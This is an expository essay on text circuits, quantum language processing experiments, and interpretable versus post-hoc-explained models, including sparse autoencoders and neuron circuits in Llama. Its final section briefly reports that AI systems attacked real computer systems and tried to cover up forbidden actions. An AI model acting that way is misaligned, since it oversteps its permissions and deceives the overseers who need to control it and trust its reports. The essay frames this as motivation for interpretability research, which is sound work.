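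Different texts can share a circuit. "Alice, who is sober, sees Bob" and "Alice is sober. Alice sees Bob" have the same circuit because they connect the same words to the same people. The circuit therefore loses whatever a writer conveys by choosing one wording over another, such as emphasis. Wang-Maścianica and colleagues prove, for a fragment of English, that every text has a circuit and every circuit comes from at least one text. Waseem (2024), in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, does the same for a fragment of Urdu, which puts its verbs last, and shows that Urdu and English texts in these fragments have identical circuits once each box is translated.

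For real text, a program has to draw the circuit. *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023) describes one that draws a circuit for each sentence and then joins the circuits along matching wires. The program relies on a separate learned tool to identify words that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Alice" in the first sentence and "she" in the second. If the tool makes a mistake, a box lands on the wrong wire and the model represents the wrong story even if the rest of its computation is correct, but a person who checks the drawing can spot the error.

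### Answering a question by overlap

To answer a question with a text circuit, the model compares the text with each possible answer, written as a statement. For "Does Alice go in the same direction as Carol?", the statements are "Alice goes in the same direction as Carol" and "Alice does not go in the same direction as Carol". Each statement has its own circuit, which becomes a test when turned upside down. The test attaches to the bottom of the text circuit on Alice's and Carol's wires. Bob's wire is irrelevant, so it is discarded. No loose wires remain, and the result is a single number, the overlap between the text and the answer. The model gives the answer with the largest overlap.

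In the example, discarding Bob leaves four numbers for Alice and Carol, in the order north–north, north–south, south–north and south–south:

- text: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- same direction: (1, 0, 0, 1)
- different directions: (0, 1, 1, 0)

Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives an overlap of 0 with "same" and 1 with "different", so the answer is no.

Learned boxes give less tidy overlaps. Duneau and colleagues convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, so overlaps of 0.3 and 0.6 would become probabilities of about 0.43 and 0.57. They considered training a separate readout for the answers, but preferred overlaps because one can read them as similarity of meaning.

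However, an overlap measures similarity, not truth. Suppose the text never mentions where Carol is going, and her wire starts at (½, ½). The two overlaps are then equal, as they should be. In a trained model they would rarely be exactly equal, and the model would give the answer with the larger overlap. It could reply that Carol's destination is not given in the text only if someone had added that statement to the list of answers.

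### From teleportation to grammar

Nothing described so far needs quantum physics, although the diagrams have been used in it. Waseem traces them to the physicist Roger Penrose, who used them to keep track of the indices of tensors, and to Günter Hotz, who invented them independently for digital circuits. In the 1990s André Joyal and Ross Street connected them rigorously to category theory. In 2004 Samson Abramsky and Coecke used the same mathematics to describe quantum protocols, and Lambek recognised his pregroups in diagrams of one such protocol, teleportation.

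In teleportation, a sender and a receiver share two linked particles. The sender measures one of them together with a third particle, whose state the sender wants to transmit. If the measurement has the right outcome, the receiver's particle ends up in the third particle's original state. In a diagram, one bent wire represents the shared pair and another represents the measurement outcome. Pulling these wires straight gives a single wire from sender to receiver.

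A bent wire carries "dogs" into "chase" in the same way. Up to a constant factor, the measurement outcome combines (a, b) and (c, d) into ac + bd, the same sum DisCoCat uses when n and nʳ cancel.

The link between physics and grammar here is the algebra of tensors. The model would work equally well if nothing in the mind or in language were quantum, and it doesn't depend on the separate claim that some ambiguous phrases show quantum-like contextuality.

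### Boxes as quantum circuits and as neural networks

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. Its state is a pair of complex numbers (α, β), and measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Operations on qubits are called gates, and some have an adjustable angle θ. One such gate turns a qubit that would certainly give 0 into one that gives 0 with probability cos²(θ/2), which is 75% when θ is 60°. A parameterised quantum circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates whose angles are set during training.

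In the quantum version of DisCoCirc, every word gets a circuit of this kind. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) gives each noun wire one qubit. A box on one wire has three angles, enough for any rotation of a single qubit, and a box on more wires has a standard pattern of gates repeated three times. The text determines how the boxes connect, and training changes only the angles.

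Quantum gates are reversible, so they can't send two different directions to the same one. But "walks north" should leave Alice heading north whichever way she was going before. Duneau and colleagues allow a box to use spare qubits and then discard them, which lets the box erase her earlier direction.

Laakkonen and colleagues avoid spare qubits because discarding them can leave a mixed state, the kind that density matrices use to represent ambiguous words. The even mixture [[½, 0], [0, ½]] has an overlap of only ½ with itself, rather than 1, so overlap doesn't measure similarity reliably when both texts are mixed. The designer therefore has to trade the circuit's ability to discard information against a reliable measure of similarity.

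A quantum computer can't output the overlap between two states directly, so Laakkonen and colleagues estimate it with the swap test, a circuit that gives 0 with probability ½ + overlap/2. Identical pure states always give 0, and states with no overlap give 0 half the time. Repeating the test and counting the 0s gives an estimate of the overlap, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

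The same text circuits can also run as neural networks. Duneau makes each box a small network and gives each wire a vector of 2 to 50 numbers. The vectors of parallel wires are concatenated, so the "follows" box takes Bob's and Carol's vectors together and returns an updated vector for each. The overlap of a text and an answer is the dot product of their vectors.

The recursive networks of the early 2010s also concatenated vectors, but they used a single matrix for every combination. In Duneau's version, each word has its own network, and the circuit's wiring limits which inputs that network can receive. On simple reading-comprehension stories, the quantum and neural versions scored within 5% of each other on two tests of generalisation and at least 10% apart on a third.

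### Sentences on a five-qubit machine

The first quantum experiments used DisCoCat, one sentence at a time. After a trial with 16 sentences in 2020, Lorenz, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *QNLP in Practice*, ran two larger tasks on a five-qubit IBM computer:

| | Food or IT | Type of relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 130 sentences | 105 noun phrases |
| Vocabulary | 17 words | 115 words |
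| Training items | 70 | 74 |
| Test items | 30 | 31 |
| Learned angles | 40 | 168 |
| Test accuracy on the quantum computer | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| Average test accuracy in simulation | 79.8% | 72.3% |

In the food-or-IT task, the model had to classify sentences as being about food, such as "chef prepares delicious meal", or about IT, such as "skillful programmer creates software". In the relative-clause task, it had to classify a noun as the subject of the clause that followed, as in "device that detects planets", or as its object, as in "device that observatory has". Guessing would score 50% on either task.

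The 83.3% is 25 correct answers out of 30, which Lorenz and colleagues found very unlikely to be luck (p ≤ 0.001). The 67.7% is 21 out of 31, and the evidence that this was not luck is much weaker (p ≤ 0.10). About a sixth of the words in the relative-clause task never occurred in the training phrases, so the model could not learn them. The quantum computer did better than the simulation on one task and worse on the other, but it ran only once on each, while the simulated figures are averages over 20 runs.

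The relative-clause task is also a strange test of a grammar-based model. Pregroup grammar gives "that" a different type in the two kinds of phrase, so anyone who could read the diagrams could have sorted all 105 phrases without training. The experiment was still useful for testing the method, because it showed that a quantum computer could learn to recover the distinction from the diagrams' wiring. Lorenz and colleagues did not aim to beat ordinary computers and said that the hardware of the time could not.

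The main technical obstacle was DisCoCat's bent wires. A bent wire stands for a particular measurement outcome. No one can force a quantum computer to produce that outcome, so the experimenters had to run each circuit many times and discard the runs with the wrong outcomes. For "person prepares tasty dinner", the obvious circuit has seven qubits, and six of them must give 0. Lorenz and colleagues redrew the diagram so that the circuit has five qubits, and four must give 0. If all outcomes were equally likely, this would increase the usable runs from 128 to 512 out of the machine's 8,192. The usable fraction shrinks exponentially as sentences get longer.

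Text circuits avoid the problem because they run from top to bottom, as quantum circuits do. A group including several of the same researchers later ran them on a trapped-ion quantum computer.

### How hard a story can be

Laakkonen and colleagues proved that computing the answers a quantum text circuit gives is BQP-hard. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A task is BQP-hard if every problem in BQP can be efficiently translated into it.

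Their proof turns quantum programs into stories. A quantum program is a list of gates, each acting on one or two qubits. Suppose that the vocabulary has:

- one qubit for each wire
- as many names as needed
- two adjectives, say "happy" and "tired", whose circuits can approximate any operation on one qubit when repeated in the right order
- a transitive verb, say "likes", that entangles two qubits, so that neither has a definite state of its own

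A quantum program can be written as a text by giving each qubit a name and replacing each gate with a few sentences: "Alice is happy. Alice is tired. Alice is happy. Alice likes Bob." The final question is whether Alice's qubit is closer to 0 or to 1, and the answer is the program's output. Anyone who could answer such questions efficiently could therefore run any efficient quantum program.

A quantum computer can also answer the questions efficiently, as long as they don't require too much precision. Moderate precision may be enough for questions about a few of the nouns. But when comparing whole texts, the overlap may shrink exponentially with the number of nouns. With 30 one-qubit nouns it could be as small as one in a billion, and the swap test would need around a billion billion runs to detect it, which would eliminate the advantage over an ordinary computer.

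The conditions on the vocabulary are easy to meet. Randomly chosen circuits for two adjectives and a transitive verb almost certainly meet them, and a trained vocabulary can be checked numerically. The proof's weakness is that it relies on unrealistic texts, with pages in which Alice is alternately happy and tired. Laakkonen and colleagues have a second proof for random texts whose word frequencies follow the statistical laws of real language, but they say that these don't resemble human writing much either. For texts that people actually write, they expect that only experiments will show whether the circuits are hard to compute.

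To conclude from the theorem that ordinary computers would struggle, we must also assume that quantum computers can efficiently solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. Nobody has proved this conjecture, written P ≠ BQP, but it was still open in November 2026, when an AI proved a different conjecture about the limits of quantum computing and some commentators announced that quantum advantage was dead.

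The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who posed that conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, rejected this reading. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about huge amounts of random data, and that most experts had not expected such speedups. The result doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers or the simulation of physics and chemistry. It also doesn't affect the hardness of text circuits, because the input to that problem is a description of a circuit, not a mass of random data to look things up in.

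Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that this particular model is hard to compute. Laakkonen and colleagues say that ordinary computers may well answer the same questions in some other way. For example, a person could keep track of the three directions in the story about Alice, Bob and Carol with pencil and paper.

They also describe an algorithm that finds which of k texts is most similar to a given one, in time that grows with √k rather than k. This speedup doesn't depend on the assumption that P ≠ BQP. But it needs a large quantum memory, which they consider unlikely in the near term, and it disappears if telling the texts apart takes too much precision.

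### Does grammar require the tensor product?

Laakkonen et al. and Duneau et al. give the same reason for using quantum text circuits even if neural networks can run text circuits. They informally state a theorem that if a model has the same abstract structure as a pregroup grammar, its way of putting spaces side by side must be analogous to the tensor product, which is exactly how quantum systems combine.

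The main alternative to the tensor product is the direct sum, which joins vectors end to end. Liu (2021), in *Language as Circuits*, notes that either operation gives vector spaces the basic structure that string diagrams need. Combining two wires that carry ten numbers each gives 100 numbers under the tensor product and 20 under the direct sum.

A pregroup grammar needs more than that basic structure, because it must be possible to pull a bent wire straight. That means creating a linked pair out of nothing, cancelling one half of it against an incoming noun v, and getting v back from the other half. With the direct sum, creating a pair out of nothing can only mean adding two fixed vectors a and b, and cancelling can only mean deleting:

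v → (v, a, b) → b

The output is b whichever noun goes in. With the tensor product, the linked pair is the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and summing over the shared index gives v, as it should.

The theorem therefore rules out Duneau's kind of neural network for DisCoCat, but text circuits don't have bent wires. Laakkonen and colleagues assume that the circuits their parser produces contain no loops, and they add bent wires only later, for extra tasks such as measuring how much a character changes during a story. They argue that DisCoCirc "ultimately" derives from pregroup grammars, by way of DisCoCat. This is true of its history, but Wang-Maścianica and colleagues obtain text circuits from a different grammar and say that several others would also work. The theorem makes the tensor product a natural but not a necessary choice for text circuits, and Duneau and colleagues accept that neural versions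 are possible and would not need a quantum computer.

A better argument for the tensor product, at least in my example, is that it can express more than separate vectors can. Suppose a text says that Carol follows Bob but doesn't say where Bob is going. The tensor product can represent this as (½, 0, 0, ½), meaning that both go north or both go south. No pair of separate vectors multiplies out to these four numbers. A neural version could still learn to mark the two wires as connected, but the design doesn't specify how, so someone would have to find the mark after training.

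The tensor product's expressiveness requires much more memory. If each character's wire carries two numbers, a story with 30 characters needs 60 numbers under the direct sum and more than a billion under the tensor product.

### Quantum mathematics on ordinary computers

An ordinary computer can do the quantum mathematics described here, including density matrices for ambiguous words and overlaps between circuits, as long as the circuits are small. Duneau and colleagues train their word circuits on ordinary computers, using short stories, and need quantum hardware only to run stories too large to simulate. Training on small circuits also helps them avoid barren plateaus, a problem in which training a large quantum circuit yields almost no information about which way to adjust its angles. Duneau also suggests trying families of quantum circuits that remain easy to simulate at any size.

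The mathematics helps interpretability by supplying the diagrams, which show what each box can affect. The neural version uses the same diagrams, so it shares this benefit, and Duneau expects the same method of inspecting pieces of a circuit to work on it. The tensor product adds a standard way to represent connections between wires.

Quantum hardware adds nothing to interpretability and makes some kinds of inspection harder. In a simulation, one can stop after any sentence and read every number. On a quantum computer, measuring the qubits disturbs them, so estimating even a few of those numbers requires rerunning the circuit many times. If a story is large enough to need the hardware, no ordinary computer can check the whole calculation. The individual words remain easy to examine, since with one qubit per wire the reversible part of "follows" is a four-by-four matrix.

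## The case for models that are interpretable by construction

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for building readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that nobody should use a black box to decide on bail, parole or medical treatment, even if it comes with an explanation. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

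### Rudin's argument and the data behind it

An "explanation" of a black box is often a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. So the imitation must be wrong in some cases, and a person given an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of them.

A simple model can imitate another model's outputs well and still be unfaithful to how that model computes them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, in a way that a simple model can't capture, and may not use race at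 all.

Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules, which an algorithm learned from data on a county in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. It is also less prone to clerical error. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

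Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability, and suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does equally well. But the evidence for equal accuracy comes mainly from structured data, such as tables whose columns, like age, already mean something to people. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin also argues from theory that limited data often leave many different models about equally accurate, and that a large set of such models probably includes one that people can read.

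Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and sound, where a single input value, such as a pixel, means nothing by itself. One response is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with learned examples, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But the comparison takes place in a layer at the end, and the layers before it are still an ordinary network.

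Text falls in between. A single word means something, but a column for "third word in the text" would have no consistent meaning, because the third word can play any role. Rudin reports no comparison on a task such as answering questions about a story, so supporters of grammar-based models need their own evidence on accuracy. They can use the argument about faithfulness, but Rudin aimed it at models that imitate other models, so it applies less directly to analysis of a network's own parts.

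### What makes a model compositionally interpretable

Rudin doubts that any single definition of interpretability could suit every field. Sean Tull, Robin Lorenz and colleagues, in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, propose a general one that covers both rule lists and text circuits. They start with a compositional model, which consists of:

- a structure: a set of wires and boxes, any equations that these must satisfy, and all the string diagrams that one can build from them
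- a semantics: the kind of process that can fill the boxes, such as neural networks, tables of probabilities or quantum operations
- a functor that assigns a particular process of that kind to each box, and so turns every diagram into a calculation

The parts get a human meaning only from an interpretation, which can be abstract or concrete. An abstract interpretation names the wires and boxes, while a concrete one also gives a meaning to the values a wire can carry. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. It uses the season to predict how much rain falls and whether the sprinkler is on, then uses those to predict how wet the ground is, and then how slippery. Labelling a wire "sprinkler" is an abstract interpretation. Adding that 1 means "on" and 0 means "off" makes it concrete.

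A model is compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has at least an abstract interpretation. Text circuits qualify because each wire stands for a person or thing and each box for what a word does to it. The wires and boxes often have no concrete interpretation, so if a text mentions Alice, perhaps nobody knows what a value of 0.7 in her vector means.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is also a compositional model. Its diagram shows word vectors passing through attention heads, which let the vector for one word take in information from the others, and then through a small neural network. The design fixes the arithmetic of each part but not what the part is about:

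| | Text circuit | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | one for each person or thing | one vector for each word |
| Boxes | verbs, adjectives and other words | attention heads and small networks |
| Contents of the boxes | learned | learned |
| Parts with a meaning by design | all wires and boxes | the words that go in and come out |

If researchers found a meaning for every remaining part, the same transformer would become compositionally interpretable without any change to its parameters. Tull and colleagues consider this unlikely. Training does not push a network towards human concepts, and dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training, tends to spread information over many neurons. These obstacles make the search for meanings harder but don't prove that it will fail.

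The definition also ignores size. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven items in mind, and considers having few parts a useful measure of interpretability for models of tabular data. For Tull and colleagues, an enormous rule-based model is as interpretable as a small one, although people may need software to search it. Rudin accepts a model that fills several pages if the reason for any one decision is short. The circuit for a novel would need to meet that standard to be of much use to a reader.

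If a transformer counts as a compositional model, the term seems to exclude nothing. Tull and colleagues agree that any network can be drawn as a diagram, and they rely on the interpretation to separate the useful diagrams from the rest. But they leave people to decide which labels are meaningful, and labels are easy to invent. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues later reformulated the definition to require that explanations match what each part computes. They note that "a mathematical function" is a valid but trivial description of a component.

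A labelled diagram is better judged by the conclusions one can draw from it. Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that they say are impossible with black boxes: no-influence arguments, diagram surgery and rewrite explanations.

### What an answer cannot depend on

A model might be asked which way Alice is going in the text "Carol walks north. Alice follows Carol. Bob walks south." The "follows" box joins Alice's wire to Carol's, but nothing joins either of them to Bob's. This proves that Bob has no effect on the answer, whatever numbers training has put in the boxes.

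Suppose that each box is a table of probabilities. Let F(a′, c′ | a, c) be the probability that the boxes on Alice's and Carol's wires turn their starting directions a and c into a′ and c′, and let G(b′ | b) be the same for Bob. Since no box joins Bob to the others, the probability of a particular outcome for all three is F times G. To get the answer about Alice alone, we add up over every possible outcome for Carol and Bob:

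P(a′) = Σ F(a′, c′ | a, c) · G(b′ | b) = [Σ F(a′, c′ | a, c)] × [Σ G(b′ | b)]

The first bracket sums over c′ and the second over b′. The second covers everything that could happen to Bob, so it equals 1, and the remaining expression contains neither b nor G. So we could replace "walks south" with any other box, or Bob with anyone else, without changing the answer about Alice.

The same reasoning applies to people whose wires connect too late to affect the answer. Tull and colleagues give the example "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire." If the question is about Bob, we ignore Alice and Claire at the bottom of the diagram. Summing over all outcomes of "spoke to" gives 1, so that box drops out. Claire's wire then passes through no box between her triangle and the point where we ignore it, so it drops out too. In general, an answer can depend only on parts of the diagram that lead down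 to it along wires.

The proof assumes that every box is a channel, which means that ignoring all its outputs is the same as ignoring all its inputs. Tables of probabilities are channels because the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1. Neural networks are too, because throwing away a network's output has the same effect as never running it. DisCoCat's bent wires are not channels, so the proof doesn't apply to DisCoCat.

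The assumption matters in practice because, without it, Bob's box could change the model's confidence about Alice. Suppose the outcomes of Bob's box added up to ½ instead of 1. Alice's overlaps with two possible answers might fall from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.15 and 0.3. After the softmax, the probabilities would change from about 0.43 and 0.57 to about 0.46 and 0.54, making the model less confident about Alice.

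The guarantee can also rule out inferences that readers would make. A reader of "Alice hired Bob. Alice runs a bakery" will probably conclude that Bob works in a bakery. If "runs a bakery" is a box on Alice's wire, it comes after her last connection with Bob, so the answer to a question that uses only Bob's wire can't depend on it. Tull and colleagues recommend the argument for texts that report facts in chronological order, and say that other texts may need boxes that are not channels.

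No-influence arguments also become less useful as more people interact. Suppose Alice meets nine people one after another and then meets the first eight again. After these 17 sentences, a downward path leads from each of the ten people's starting points to everyone's final state, so the diagram no longer rules out any influence. Shared places speed this up, since "Alice is in the kitchen. Bob is in the kitchen" connects Alice to Bob through the kitchen's wire. Tull and colleagues say that ordinary neural networks usually offer no such guarantees because everything in them connects to everything else, and much the same is true of a text circuit for a densely connected story.

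A path only makes influence possible, however, and a designer could block some paths by restricting the boxes. For example, the "follows" box could leave the leader's wire unchanged, but the model would then never learn that being followed can frighten people. Even without such restrictions, a dense circuit has one advantage over an ordinary network, because every path runs through named boxes.

### Replacing one box

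Diagram surgery means changing part of a diagram and seeing how this affects the output. It generalises a method from causal modelling. For example, to predict what would happen if a government forced people not to smoke, a researcher replaces the box that determines whether someone smokes with a fixed "no" and leaves the box that determines lung cancer unchanged.

In the story about Alice, Bob and Claire, suppose the question is whether Bob is employed. We can replace the "hired" box with "fired", or remove it, and recalculate. With invented numbers, the results might be:

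| In place of "hired" | Employed | Not employed |
|---|---|---|
| hired (unchanged) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fired | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This pattern suggests that the original answer came from "hired". If "fired" had also given 0.9, the answer would have had to come from somewhere else, perhaps from Bob's starting vector, because most people called Bob in the training texts had jobs. Replacing Bob's triangle with one for a different name would test that.

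Anyone could make the same change to the words and give the new text to an ordinary chatbot. Tull and colleagues reply that the circuit also guarantees that Claire is irrelevant, so one can study the rest of the diagram without her. More importantly, surgery can reach points in the calculation that no edit to the text can reach. For example, they suggest attaching a classifier to a network that reads a film review one word at a time, to show how the network's estimate of the reviewer's opinion changes after "not" and again after "good".

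Surgery also works on an ordinary network if its parameters are available. It explains something only if the old and new parts both have a meaning, and it assumes that the rest of the model still behaves normally after the change. Tull and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods because they test models on inputs unlike their training data, but surgery has the same problem if it puts an unfamiliar vector on a wire. Swapping one trained word for another is safer, because the result is usually a text that the model could have been given.

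Even when an operation succeeds, we learn only about the model, not about the world. Tull and colleagues discuss a bank that tells a rejected applicant they would have got the loan with a higher salary and two pets. The applicant could buy the pets and change the model's output without becoming any more likely to repay.

### Proving an answer from rules

Surgery compares two different calculations, whereas a rewrite explanation shows that two calculations must give the same result. Tull and colleagues illustrate it with a short story that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, and then has Alice follow Bob. The question is where Alice is. Suppose that the boxes satisfy two equations, which in words are:

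- Following: after "X follows Y", asking where X is gives the same answer as asking where Y is.
- Location: after "X is in Y", asking where X is gives the answer Y.

The calculation then simplifies in three steps:

1. Claire and the garden drop out, because no downward path leads from them to the answer.
2. By the following rule, we can ask where Bob is instead of where Alice is.
3. By the location rule, the answer is the kitchen.

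Each step replaces part of the diagram with an equal part. The equations hold whatever values the wires carry, so the proof works for any names, and it also works for longer texts. If 40 people follow one another in a line behind Bob, we apply the rule for "follows" 40 times and still get the answer "kitchen", even if the training texts never had more than three people. Testing on a finite set of stories could not establish this for every length.

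A black box doesn't support this kind of reasoning, even when its answers seem to. Suppose a bank's language model judges employed homeowners to be reliable and gives loans to applicants described as reliable. It doesn't follow that the model gives loans to applicants described as employed homeowners, because it may process that description differently. Now suppose the model reads word by word and keeps only a single vector as it goes. If "employed homeowner" and "reliable" leave it with the same vector, everything it computes afterwards must be the same, so both applicants get the same decision.

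In a trained model, such equations will usually hold only approximately, so we need to measure the errors. For tables of probabilities, we can define the distance between two boxes as the largest total difference between their outputs on any single input. For example, outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (1, 0) differ by 0.02. The size of a box, written ‖f‖, is the most by which it can multiply such a difference. Tull and colleagues suggest using a measure for which ‖g ∘ f‖ ≤ ‖g‖ ‖f‖, where g ∘ f means "f followed by g". The size defined here satisfies this inequality, so we can use it to work out how the errors add up.

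Suppose that we replace f with g somewhere in a diagram, and that their distance is at most ε. Let k be everything above the replaced part and h everything below it. These processes are linear, so the change in the whole diagram is

h ∘ f ∘ k − h ∘ g ∘ k = h ∘ (f − g) ∘ k,

and its size is at most ‖h‖ · ε · ‖k‖. Tables of probabilities have size 1, because their outcomes always add up to 1. One replacement therefore changes the result by at most ε. If a proof passes through diagrams D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ, the total change is no more than the sum of the individual changes:

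‖D₀ − Dₙ‖ ≤ ‖D₀ − D₁‖ + … + ‖Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ‖ ≤ nε

If both rules hold to within 0.02 and 48 people follow one another behind Bob, the proof uses the rule about following 48 times and the location rule once, so the total error is at most 49 × 0.02 = 0.98. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other answers gain whatever "kitchen" loses, and it can lose at most half the total error, or 0.49. Its probability is at least 0.51, so it is still the most likely answer. With a 49th follower, the proof no longer guarantees this. The real error may be much smaller, because the bound adds the errors as if they all went in the same direction.

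Neural networks are nonlinear and can magnify differences. If each box below a replaced part can enlarge a difference by 10%, twenty boxes can turn an error of 0.02 into about 0.13. This doesn't affect the line of followers, because the replaced part there always includes the question, which comes last.

Some diagrammatic proofs have worse bounds. In *Picture-perfect Quantum Key Distribution*, Kissinger, Tull and Westerbaan (2017) use diagrams to show that an eavesdropper who barely disturbs a quantum channel can learn almost nothing from it. If the disturbance is at most ε, the conclusion holds to within N√ε, where N depends only on the size of the system, so making it ten times more precise requires a disturbance a hundred times smaller. The proof also relies on a theorem about quantum processes, so its errors don't simply add up as they do in proofs that only replace parts.

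Using any of these bounds requires knowing ε. For tables of probabilities, a finite number of checks is enough to find ε, because the largest error always occurs when each wire has a definite value. If two people can each be in ten places, 100 checks show exactly how well the rule about one person following another holds. For neural networks, a finite number of tests is generally not enough, because the wires can carry infinitely many vectors and the network may behave differently on untested ones.

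Researchers also need a way to obtain the equations. Tull and colleagues suggest building them into the model, rewarding the model for satisfying them during training, or looking for them afterwards. As of their 2024 paper, nobody had shown that rewrite explanations work in practice for anything richer than the standard interpretable models, such as rule lists, though Duneau and colleagues used similar equations to examine a trained text circuit.

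A built-in rule is exact, but it applies the same way to every text. For example, a designer could give each person a separate wire for their location and make the box for "follows" copy the leader's location to the follower. If a text said that Bob is in the kitchen and that Alice follows him on social media, a model that used this box for both kinds of following would always put Alice in the kitchen.

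## The case for interpreting ordinary networks after training

Today's capable language models are transformers, and nobody has built a text circuit that can perform the same tasks. Researchers who favour post-hoc interpretability therefore focus on understanding transformers. A proof about a text circuit gives no assurance about the chatbots that companies have already released.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the AI company Anthropic wants this kind of analysis now. AI systems, including Anthropic's, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what inside the models led them to do this. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less than it used to.

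Networks are also unusually easy to experiment on, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Someone with a network's parameters can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again, whereas neuroscientists can record only part of a brain's activity.

### Sparse features

Each layer of a transformer contains a small neural network, whose middle units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to a running total that carries information about a word from layer to layer.

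A single neuron can respond to unrelated things, which makes a network harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so represents a concept by a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

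A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of features,

f = g(W(x − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned and g usually replaces negative numbers with 0. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once.

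Suppose two neurons represent three features, with the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.6, 0.8) for Texas. The activations (3, 4) could mean 3 of cats plus 4 of cars, or 5 of Texas. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but training favours Texas because it uses one feature with a total of 5, rather than two with a total of 7. Either neuron would be hard to interpret by itself, because the first responds to both cats and Texas, and the second to both cars and Texas.

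Anthropic later scaled the method up from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. But the autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and the leftover error has no interpretation. Since the autoencoder is a second model that imitates part of the first, Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to it.

### Tracing a circuit

An explanation of a network also has to show how its features and neurons work together. In this field, a circuit is a small set of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Unlike a text circuit, this kind of circuit has to be found in the trained network.

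*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 neurons. The main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do", although "managers" is closer to the verb. Each of the four sentence patterns has 300 sentence pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

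To find the circuit, they scored each neuron. They took the difference between its activations on the singular and plural versions of a sentence, and multiplied it by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the model's preference for the right verb. If a neuron's activation is 2 for "parents" and 0.5 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the preference, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

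The test then replaces every other neuron's activation with its average over many sentences, so that it carries no information about this one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(preference with the circuit alone − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the whole model − preference with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. Suppose that the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the model with no neurons by 0. The faithfulness is then 0.95. A measure called completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the job too.

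Arora and colleagues got close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0 with about 200 neurons. When they also removed most of the connections between neurons, leaving about 100,000, faithfulness was still over 80%.

This is a strong result for a model that nobody designed to be explained, but it establishes less than "faithfulness" suggests. The attention heads keep running normally during the test, so the circuit doesn't explain what they do. The formula also compares averages, so if the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points on each of two sentences, a circuit that prefers it by 6 on one and 2 on the other still scores 1. And while the score shows that these 200 neurons are enough to produce the behaviour, it doesn't show what each of them does.

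Gauderis and colleagues call agreement between outputs "behavioural faithfulness". They distinguish it from "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the steps of an explanation to match the steps inside the model.

Arora and colleagues came closer to checking the steps when they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 whose descriptions, written by another language model, were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then turned each group up or down. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if the model first works out the state and then its capital. Adjusting every group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

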